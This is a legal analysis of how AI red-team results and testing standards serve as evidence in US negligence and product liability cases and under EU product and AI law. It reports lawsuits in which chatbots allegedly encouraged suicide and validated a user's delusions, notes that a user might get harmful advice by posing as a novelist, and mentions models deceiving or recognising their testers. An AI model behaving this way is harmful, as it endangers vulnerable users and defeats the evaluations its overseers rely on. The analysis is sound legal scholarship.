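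A failed test is a more specific warning than the neighbours gave. If testers got the chatbot to recommend a poisonous mixture in March and a customer received the same advice in June, the company will struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Reports of earlier accidents can have the same effect. According to Hurwitz and Lu, a federal appeals court in *Crawford v. ITW Food Equipment* (2020) treated a workplace safety agency's reports on earlier incidents as relevant to what the manufacturer knew.

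Every serious red team finds failures, so knowing about one doesn't by itself make a company negligent. The jury will want to know what the company did next, such as retraining the model, adding a filter, removing a feature, warning users or delaying the launch. Cancelling the launch, as Meta said it did in the New Mexico case, is about the best response a company can give to a failed test. If the chatbot company launched anyway, it should be able to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. It should also have someone review each flagged reply, because an unexplained false alarm in the files looks just like a danger the company ignored.

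Some failures have no known technical fix, and scholars disagree about whether negligence law covers them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for advanced AI, argues that it doesn't cover harms that no available precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too large. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument is legally stronger, but the principle will rarely decide a case about a customer service chatbot, which is useful to many people and can usually be made safer by restricting what it discusses.

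Companies also create evidence when they write testing policies. If the chatbot company launches with an attack success rate above its own limit, it may still have taken reasonable care, because the limit may be stricter than the law requires. But jurors will probably take the departure seriously, because the company chose that limit when it was not defending a lawsuit. Hurwitz and Lu note that departing from one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence if it increases the risk, citing a Massachusetts case, *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006). In that case, the defendant's truck lacked the back-up alarm that company policy required.

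The company's best response would be a record, made at the time, of why it granted an exception. The reason might be, for example, that the extra failures were all mild rudeness. If the only recorded reason is that a manager wanted to meet the launch date, the customer's lawyer will use the record against the company.

Knowledge matters even more for punitive damages. They usually require something like conscious disregard of a serious risk, which is hard to prove without evidence of what people inside the company knew. A failed test and an email overruling the testers could be that evidence. Ramakrishnan thinks knowingly releasing a model with a highly significant risk of egregious behaviour might well justify punitive damages. Good testing can also protect a company from them. Hurwitz and Lu cite several decisions in which compliance with standards weighed against punitive damages, and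 others in which ignoring known safety guidance supported them. A company that tested honestly but inadequately may owe the customer compensation but not punitive damages.

A company can't escape all this by never testing, because negligence law also asks what a careful company would have discovered.

### What the lawsuits against OpenAI allege

Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of cutting its testing short. The best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. It also alleges that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

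Other complaints make similar allegations. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the claimant alleges that ChatGPT validated a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her. The complaint also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board, knowing that testing had been cut short.

If the claimants prove these allegations, they will have evidence that OpenAI departed from its own plan and ignored internal warnings. But they will also have to prove causation. A week is a short time to test a major model, but the missing weeks matter only if they would have included tests that could have found the problem. More red-teaming for bomb recipes, for instance, wouldn't have shown how the model behaves over months of conversation with a suicidal teenager. What the test plan covered, which the claimants can seek in discovery, may therefore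 matter more than how long the testing lasted.

Another allegation in the Raine case fits the Hand formula better. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family says OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, the burden of the precaution was probably small, since the company had already built much of it. But OpenAI could argue that cutting off a suicidal person also carries risks.

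OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In the filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before using it. The repeated directions to seek help suggest that some safeguards worked, but the family can ask why so many signs of danger didn't trigger a stronger response.

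The rulings described in early reports on these cases were procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 California lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. In a separate federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the lawsuit in favour of the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

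Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents some of the claimants, announced three further lawsuits on 16 October and expects them to join the coordinated proceedings. In the announcement, it alleges negligence and insufficient safeguards but doesn't mention shortened testing.

The closest thing to a ruling on the substance came in a case against a different company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A federal judge declined to dismiss the claims against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). At that stage a judge generally assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the judge didn't weigh any evidence about care. The parties have reportedly settled, so a jury probably never will weigh that evidence either.

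### Should some malfunctions speak for themselves?

Ramakrishnan would let some claimants reach a jury without test evidence, an expert or internal documents. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as actively encouraging a user to commit suicide, he thinks that behaviour should be enough for a jury to find a breach. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

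The proposal builds on an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury can infer that someone was careless, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone is. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction similarly suggests that the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

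He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The chatbot's advice about cleaning products probably wouldn't meet the first definition, since a person who gave the same advice by mistake wouldn't be a criminal. It could meet the second, because customers expect a company not to tell them to make poisonous gas.

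Ramakrishnan expects most claimants with such cases could find enough evidence of negligence anyway. He worries about the cost, which lowers settlements and may stop some people from suing. Experts may also be hard to hire. Many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and their organisations depend on those developers for access to models.

Under the weaker version, the customer could get to the jury with little more than the chat log and proof of injury, and the company's tests would matter mainly as a defence. Under the stronger version, the tests could decide the case, and missing logs or vague attack success rates would count against the company.

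One objection is that claimants who don't need internal documents will stop looking for them. Lawsuits have helped expose dangerous cars and prompt recalls, partly because lawyers had to investigate how companies made decisions. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He also thinks claimants will keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing increases punitive damages. The complaints against OpenAI support this prediction, since they contain detailed allegations about decisions inside the company.

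A more serious problem is that rare failures happen to careful developers too. Suppose careful companies' chatbots give dangerous advice in reply to 0.05 per cent of questions about mixing products, and careless companies' chatbots do so for 0.1 per cent. If one company in five is careless and all have the same number of users, the chance that a dangerous reply came from a careless company is one in three, which isn't enough to find negligence on the balance of probabilities.

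The inference is much stronger for Ramakrishnan's own examples. A model that encourages a suicidal teenager over many conversations has failed repeatedly, in a situation that any developer of a popular chatbot should expect. Courts could therefore limit the doctrine to sustained or especially predictable failures, which would probably exclude a single bad answer about cleaning products.

They would also have to separate malfunction from misuse. Ramakrishnan doesn't want developers to be liable for every abuse of a useful capability, and he thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. But some cases are both. A suicidal user might get harmful advice by pretending to write a novel, and whether that is a malfunction depends on how easily the model should have detected the pretence. The parties would probably use red-team results to argue about that, so the doctrine would save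 the claimant less work in these cases than Ramakrishnan hopes.

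## Product liability and public safety claims

The injured customer can also sue the chatbot company under product liability law. In a negligence case, the jury judges the company's conduct, but under strict liability the company has to pay if a defect in its product caused the injury, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Claimants often bring both kinds of claim. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the claimant pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

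The decision to test and the size of the testing budget are evidence of care, so they matter much less here. The testers' findings about the chatbot and any fixes they tried still matter.

US law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A dangerous reply fits more naturally under design, because every user gets the same software, and a tendency to give one dangerous reply in a thousand is present in every copy. But the customer could argue that the reply is a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle, because it departs from what the company intended. If a court agreed, the clean result on 520 prompts would be almost useless to the company, since liability wouldn't depend on how rare the defect was.

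### What test results show about design and warnings

Under the risk-utility test, one of the two main tests for a design defect, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The parties usually argue about whether a safer design was feasible, and many states require the claimant to prove that one was. California's rule is more favorable to claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Gaps in a test report would then weaken the manufacturer's case, because it has the burden of proof.

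The most useful test for a claimant compares two designs. Suppose the company's engineers sent 2,000 prompts about household chemicals to the chatbot with and without an extra filter, and got 40 dangerous replies without the filter and 8 with it. The company launched without the filter because it also refused 3 per cent of ordinary questions about cleaning products. The claimant can then point to a safer design that the company built and tested itself. The company can point to the refusals, but a customer who gets no answer can read the label on the bottle. I expect most jurors would therefore prefer the filter.

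 The answer would change if the filter refused half of all questions.

A clean result helps the company under this legal test by putting an upper limit on the risk, although 0.57 per cent is not a very low limit. It doesn't help much if a fix is cheap, because a small risk can still be worth removing. If the chatbot fails an adversarial test and no fix is known, the customer's case is harder in states that require a safer alternative, but the customer could still propose a chatbot that doesn't discuss mixing chemicals at all.

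Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited this test to cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience, and generally barred experts from testifying about what ordinary consumers expect. The customer would argue that nobody expects a shop's chatbot to recommend making poisonous gas. A low attack success rate is a poor answer, because ordinary consumers have no expectations about attack success rates. The company would do better to argue that chatbot failures are too technical for jurors to judge from everyday experience. If the judge agreed, the case would move to the risk-utility test, where the company's test results would count for more.

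The company's knowledge matters again in failure-to-warn claims. Even under strict liability, California requires warnings only about risks that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available, when the manufacturer distributed the product. As in negligence, the company's failed tests and threat model are evidence that it knew of the risk, and a clean test result does little to offset that evidence.

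Publishing a failure found in red-teaming in a system card probably wouldn't count as warning the customer, who is unlikely to have read it. It might count as a warning from the model's developer to the company that built a chatbot on the model. The customer also has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury, and red-team results don't show whether people read warnings.

### Whether the jury hears about compliance

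The company may also have a certificate showing that it followed a recognised testing framework. Under Section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of US law that Hurwitz and Lu quote, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance is proper evidence that a product isn't defective, but it is never conclusive. Most states also let jurors hear about voluntary industry standards.

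Pennsylvania doesn't let manufacturers defend a product's design by showing that it met government or industry standards. After a mobile scaffold collapsed under Michael Sullivan, its maker, Werner, tried to introduce such evidence, but the trial judge excluded it. On appeal, according to DLA Piper (2024), Werner argued that the risk-utility test invites jurors to consider whether a manufacturer acted reasonably, and that a manufacturer that follows safety standards is more likely to have done so. In the lead opinion of the state's Supreme Court in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Mundy (2023) rejected the argument. She reasoned that compliance evidence "does not prove any characteristic of the product" and draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct instead.

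Hurwitz and Lu present this as the court's holding, but Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* explains that only three of the six justices joined the lead opinion. A fourth agreed with the result but thought the record inadequate to settle the legal question, and two dissented. As the title indicates, only one other state excludes such evidence.

Mundy's reasoning applies well to the certificate, which mainly shows that the company followed a process, but badly to the red-team results. The replies to 520 prompts are direct evidence of a characteristic of the product, namely how often it gives dangerous advice. A company sued in Pennsylvania should therefore offer the measurements and leave out the name of the framework. The customer could still object if the company's witness testified at length about the testers' effort.

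Courts elsewhere will usually admit the certificate, but some commentators overestimate its legal effect. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations* says that following widely adopted standards can be dispositive in most strict liability cases about AI. The source it cites for the majority rule supports only the much weaker point that many states admit standards as evidence.

Compliance becomes a complete defence when federal law displaces state claims, a doctrine called preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device blocked state claims about its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug label that the federal regulator had approved. The outcomes differed mostly because Congress had expressly limited state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs. A company that tests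 its chatbot under a voluntary framework has no comparable federal approval to rely on.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law doesn't apply if the court decides that a chatbot is a service, or that its replies are merely information. The best-known ruling on this question is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a teenager's suicide. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, but that several had treated apps as products when the complaint was about their design. She allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving the characters human mannerisms.

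This distinction is a problem for the customer, whose complaint is about bad advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a reference book to identify wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents weren't a product, so the two couldn't sue the publisher in strict liability. To avoid the same result, the customer should blame the missing filter instead of the words of the reply. The engineers' comparison would then help show that a safer design existed and that the danger depended on a design choice.

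Conway also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and helped integrate it. The complaint cited internal Google reports about the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier Google model. Conway wrote that the allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. A model developer's red-team report could therefore count against the developer in a lawsuit over another company's app.

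The ruling addressed only whether the claims could go forward. The court did not decide whether the app was defective, and it may never do so. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that the companies had agreed "in principle" to settle several such lawsuits. The court then dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026). Other judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling.

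In three lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The April 2026 ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI* was procedural and didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The official name of the California proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, doesn't settle the question either.

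Social media cases may provide the next guidance. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes courts as still divided over whether platform features are products. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in negligence for addictive design, so claimants can evidently win large design cases without a decision on that question.

### The European Union's new directive

European legislators have settled most of this question in the new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) cover AI systems and cloud-based software. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* points out that a business that sells an AI tool under its own trademark can count as the manufacturer even if another company developed it. The chatbot company therefore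 couldn't tell the customer to sue the model's developer instead.

The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from product liability. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The chatbot company might cite this case, but the customer has a good counterargument because software generated the advice, and software is a product.

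The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt national laws. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but under the recitals, a substantial modification by software update counts as a new entry into service, so a major model upgrade in 2027 could bring an old chatbot under the new rules. Claimants need to check that their country has met the deadline, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can.

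Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, the needs of its users and the relevant safety requirements. A clean report helps the manufacturer if the prompts covered the uses it should have foreseen. Unlike in Pennsylvania, compliance with safety requirements also counts, but it isn't conclusive. CMS suggests that a manufacturer's knowledge of harmful outputs from red-teaming could make the tool defective. That seems slightly off, because the legal standard is objective. A failed red-team test matters mainly as evidence of what the product does, whether or not the manufacturer knew about it.

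Many European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under Article 9 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. If a chatbot's developer produces a clean test report but withholds records of failed test rounds that the court ordered it to disclose, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the chatbot was defective.

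**Other presumptions of defect.** The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A clean test score doesn't excuse the breach. The same presumption applies if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes, an example from the recitals. A chatbot that recommends poisonous gas in answer to an ordinary question might qualify, and 520 good replies would do little to show that the harmful reply wasn't a malfunction.

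A clean test report is more useful to the company when the claimant relies on technical complexity. If that complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal link to the damage, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The company can use its test results to argue that a defect isn't likely, and if the court presumes the defect or link, the company can rebut that presumption. The claimant's expert can respond by reproducing the dangerous reply.

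Article 11 gives the manufacturer a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was such that nobody could have discovered the defect. A clean test report is limited evidence for this defence because it mostly shows that the company's own testers found nothing. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew. If a researcher had already published an attack that produces the dangerous reply, the defence would probably fail.

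The relevant period also continues as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, for example through updates. A company that hosts its own chatbot therefore can't rely on what people knew at launch. Member states can keep or introduce certain exceptions to this defence, so the same report may be less useful in some countries than in others.

A separate defence applies when complying with legal requirements caused the defect. It would cover a company only if the law had forced it to build the chatbot with the dangerous design, so passing a legally required test isn't enough.

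### Test scores as claims to the public

A company can also face legal action over what it says about its tests, even if nobody is injured. Consumer protection laws prohibit deceptive claims, and a published score counts as a claim. New Mexico's first-phase case against Meta was of this type.

The clearest example involving an AI error rate is the Texas attorney general's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the figure was false.

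The figure would have been hard to support. By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries without one severe hallucination to show a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence. It would also have needed a careful definition of "severe" and reviewers who rarely missed such hallucinations. In the settlement, Pieces agreed that if it advertised such metrics, it would either disclose what they meant and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. Kaur wants much the same details in red-team reports.

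A result from a real test can also mislead if the test was too narrow. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The commission alleged that the detector had been built for academic writing and was only 53 per cent accurate on general text in independent tests. A company that tests only whether its chatbot gives out recipes for poisonous gas, and then advertises the chatbot as "safe", could face a similar complaint.

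The largest current cases are against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also allege that OpenAI rushed successive releases with too little safety testing, and that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. In a separate count, Iowa alleges that OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents was itself part of the wrongdoing.

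In the private lawsuits, claimants use the allegation of rushed testing to show carelessness. The states can use it to argue that OpenAI had no adequate basis for telling parents and other users that its products were safe. That may be easier to prove, because the states don't have to show that another week of tests would have prevented a particular death. But they must identify statements specific enough to be misleading, because courts often dismiss vague praise such as "our best model yet" as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

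Precise figures don't have that protection. If the chatbot company advertises "520 attacks, no failures", the claim could mislead customers just as it could mislead jurors, even though it is true. The company would be at less legal risk if it added the upper bound on the failure rate and mentioned any earlier rounds that the same version failed.

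## Testing standards and proof of regulatory compliance

To check whether a company tested its AI system properly, a regulator needs a definition of proper testing. Legislatures mostly leave the details to standards bodies. The main one for AI in the United States is NIST. ISO and IEC write international standards, and CEN and CENELEC write European ones. National standards bodies send experts to the committees that write these international and European standards, and many of these experts work for companies that will have to follow them.

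A testing standard can set a method, such as how to choose prompts and score replies, and a pass mark, the result a system needs to be considered good enough. If a chatbot company says its test of 520 prompts "met the standard", a regulator needs to know which of these, if any, the standard sets.

### What the standards bodies have written

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has four headings, govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", NIST suggests evaluating a system for safety, security and resilience, and involving people who didn't build it. The framework doesn't set a test method or a pass mark, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The chatbot company could therefore follow all of it and still launch with any attack success rate it was willing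 to tolerate.

The Generative AI Profile, which NIST added in July 2024, comes closer to a method. It covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, including red-teaming a system to see whether attackers can misuse it or take it over with planted instructions. An appendix compares red teams of members of the public, of experts, of both, and of people working with AI tools. NIST warns that the quality of the results depends on the team's expertise, and advises organisations to analyse the results further before basing decisions on them. But the profile doesn't specify how many attempts to make, how to score a reply or what failure rate is acceptable.

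NIST doesn't certify companies for following these documents, but a company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The certificate covers the company's management system, which includes its policies, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for fixing problems. The standard contains no red-teaming method and no pass mark for a model, so the company chooses how to test its AI systems and what criteria to use, and has to document both. If it sets a limit of 5 per cent on the attack success rate and always stays below it, an auditor can certify the company without deciding whether 5 per cent is safe.

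A manufacturer can hold a certificate for its quality system and still sell an unsafe product, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the certifier had no general duty to examine the implants or make surprise inspections, though it had to act on evidence that the implants might not comply. PIP legally needed that certificate to sell the implants in Europe, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, and its auditors have even less reason to run adversarial tests on a client's chatbot.

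Standards for the tests themselves are less advanced. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, the ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48. The published ones include a series on the robustness of neural networks, which offers methods for measuring how a network copes with altered inputs but no general pass mark. It suits image classifiers better than chatbots. The committee was still working on its series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, one planned part of which is about red-teaming. That part may eventually supply a method. A pass mark is much less likely, because the committee writes for every kind of AI system. (Insurers have a separate interest in a private standard called AIUC-1.)

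In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the AI Act. It had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was developing 35. The most relevant finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, shows that members approved it in June and gives a publication date of 4 August. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so it contains no red-teaming method or pass mark.

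JTC 21's standards on risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were still drafts in July. The committee did not send its draft on logging to members for comment until May, according to CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Logging rules could help a court reconstruct a dangerous conversation, but they don't specify how a red team should attack a system. None of the main European standards on Luxembourg's list has red-teaming or robustness in its title. The cybersecurity draft is the closest, but there is no final version yet that a company could claim to have met.

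### The AI Act's testing duty for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful and widespread enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks.

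The article sets no pass mark, and most of the standardised protocols it refers to don't exist yet. But the duty to document adversarial testing is already clear, so a developer that tests its model thoroughly and keeps no usable record has broken the rule. Documenting a worrying failure satisfies that duty, but the developer must then also reduce the risk it found.

Building a product on someone else's model doesn't by itself give the chatbot company this duty under Article 55. An ordinary customer service chatbot also isn't a high-risk system under the Act. The company has to tell customers they are talking to an AI, but the Act doesn't require it to red-team the chatbot for dangerous cleaning advice. An injured customer therefore can't prove a breach of Article 55 by showing that the company's tests were poor.

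Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer should therefore expect the Commission to run its own tests to check the developer's results.

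### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, gives developers more detail. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, testing for a chemical weapons risk with 520 fixed prompts would not be acceptable, because a clean result on so few prompts can't conclusively rule out that risk.

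The code addresses several reasons why a test score may not reflect how a model behaves in use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must draw out the model's abilities as well as people who might misuse it could, and must minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers. Signatories might give the model more computing time, better tools or additional training before a test. A developer that sends each prompt only once, to a model that recognises the test, would struggle to show that it had met these requirements.

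Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions, for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a developer that can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. These evaluators should have access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Results from that version can make the released product look less safe in court than it is.

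The code therefore sets requirements for testing methods but doesn't prescribe a specific test or pass mark. Developers define levels of risk for their own models, state which levels they will accept and explain why. Two signatories could get the same score on the same test and make opposite decisions about release while both following the code.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

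CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the code might also shape expectations outside Europe. An American claimant might cite it to show that stronger testing was available and competitors had agreed to do it. That argument would be stronger against a model developer than against the chatbot company, to which the code isn't addressed.

### Robustness and the delay for high-risk systems

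Suppose the chatbot company also sells a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including, where appropriate, inputs designed to make the model err. The company has to declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use.

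Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and tasks the Commission only with encouraging others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires the company to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance. The company therefore sets its own pass mark, but it must defend that mark as appropriate for the system's purpose and cannot choose it after seeing the score. For most high-risk uses, including this one, the company also carries out its own conformity assessment.

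None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. EU legislators' reasons included delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

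A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities, which might include this one, must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A company could therefore launch an untested private product in November 2027 and avoid Article 15 for as long as it made no significant design changes. Developers update AI systems so often that few will probably want to hold off on such changes for long.

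The same regulation added a ban to the AI Act for which adversarial tests could matter immediately. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For a system with a legitimate purpose, the ban applies if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions against it. A red team that repeatedly gets a banned image with ordinary prompts has good evidence that the outcome is reproducible.

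The developer needs tests for its defence as well. According to the regulation's recitals, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A developer can hardly demonstrate a reduction without measuring it, preferably by having attackers try to get around the safeguards. But legislators didn't say how large a reduction is sufficient. They recognised that testing can itself produce illegal material, and mentioned red-teaming as a legitimate activity where national law provides a defence for it.

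### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a system that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, but only once the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette, has cited the standard. For the emergency-call system, a regulator would have to assume that the system met the covered requirements and look for evidence that it didn't. Without such a standard, the company has to explain why its level of robustness is appropriate.

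A standard published by CEN and CENELEC creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act and submits it for citation only if it does. In June, the catalogue entry for EN 18286 still marked it "Not Harmonized". Even a citation would do little for the emergency-call system's red-team report, because EN 18286 is a quality management standard and doesn't cover Article 15's robustness requirement. Companies that want a presumption of conformity with that requirement have to wait for a standard that covers it.

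The Code of Practice has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available, but according to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity. A signatory still has to persuade the Commission that it did what it promised and that this satisfied the law.

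### Why the presumption doesn't decide a damages claim

If a robustness standard exists in 2028, a company could follow it and still be sued by a patient whose ambulance came late because the company's system ranked a heart attack as a minor complaint. The presumption of conformity applies to the AI Act's requirements, whereas the patient would claim that the product was defective or the company careless. The Act gives injured people no right to damages, and in 2025 the Commission abandoned its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. The court would apply the Product Liability Directive and national negligence law, under which following safety rules is relevant but not conclusive.

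Under the directive, a product is presumed defective if it violates a relevant mandatory safety requirement, but compliance does not create a presumption that the product is free of defects.

The standard may also not address what went wrong. If its tests covered attackers who try to manipulate the ranking, but the patient's call failed because of background noise and a strong accent, compliance is weak evidence that the company dealt with the danger. Compliance is also weak evidence if the company changed the model after its assessment. The patient's lawyer should ask which requirements the standard covered and whether any concerned calls like this one.

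Under Article 82 of the AI Act, national authorities can find that a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even though it meets all the Act's requirements. They must then require the company to take appropriate measures. It would therefore be odd for a civil court to treat compliance as proof of safety.

Still, the presumption could help the company indirectly. Following the standard would have required it to test and keep records, and it could use those records to show that it took care.

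### What American developers have to publish

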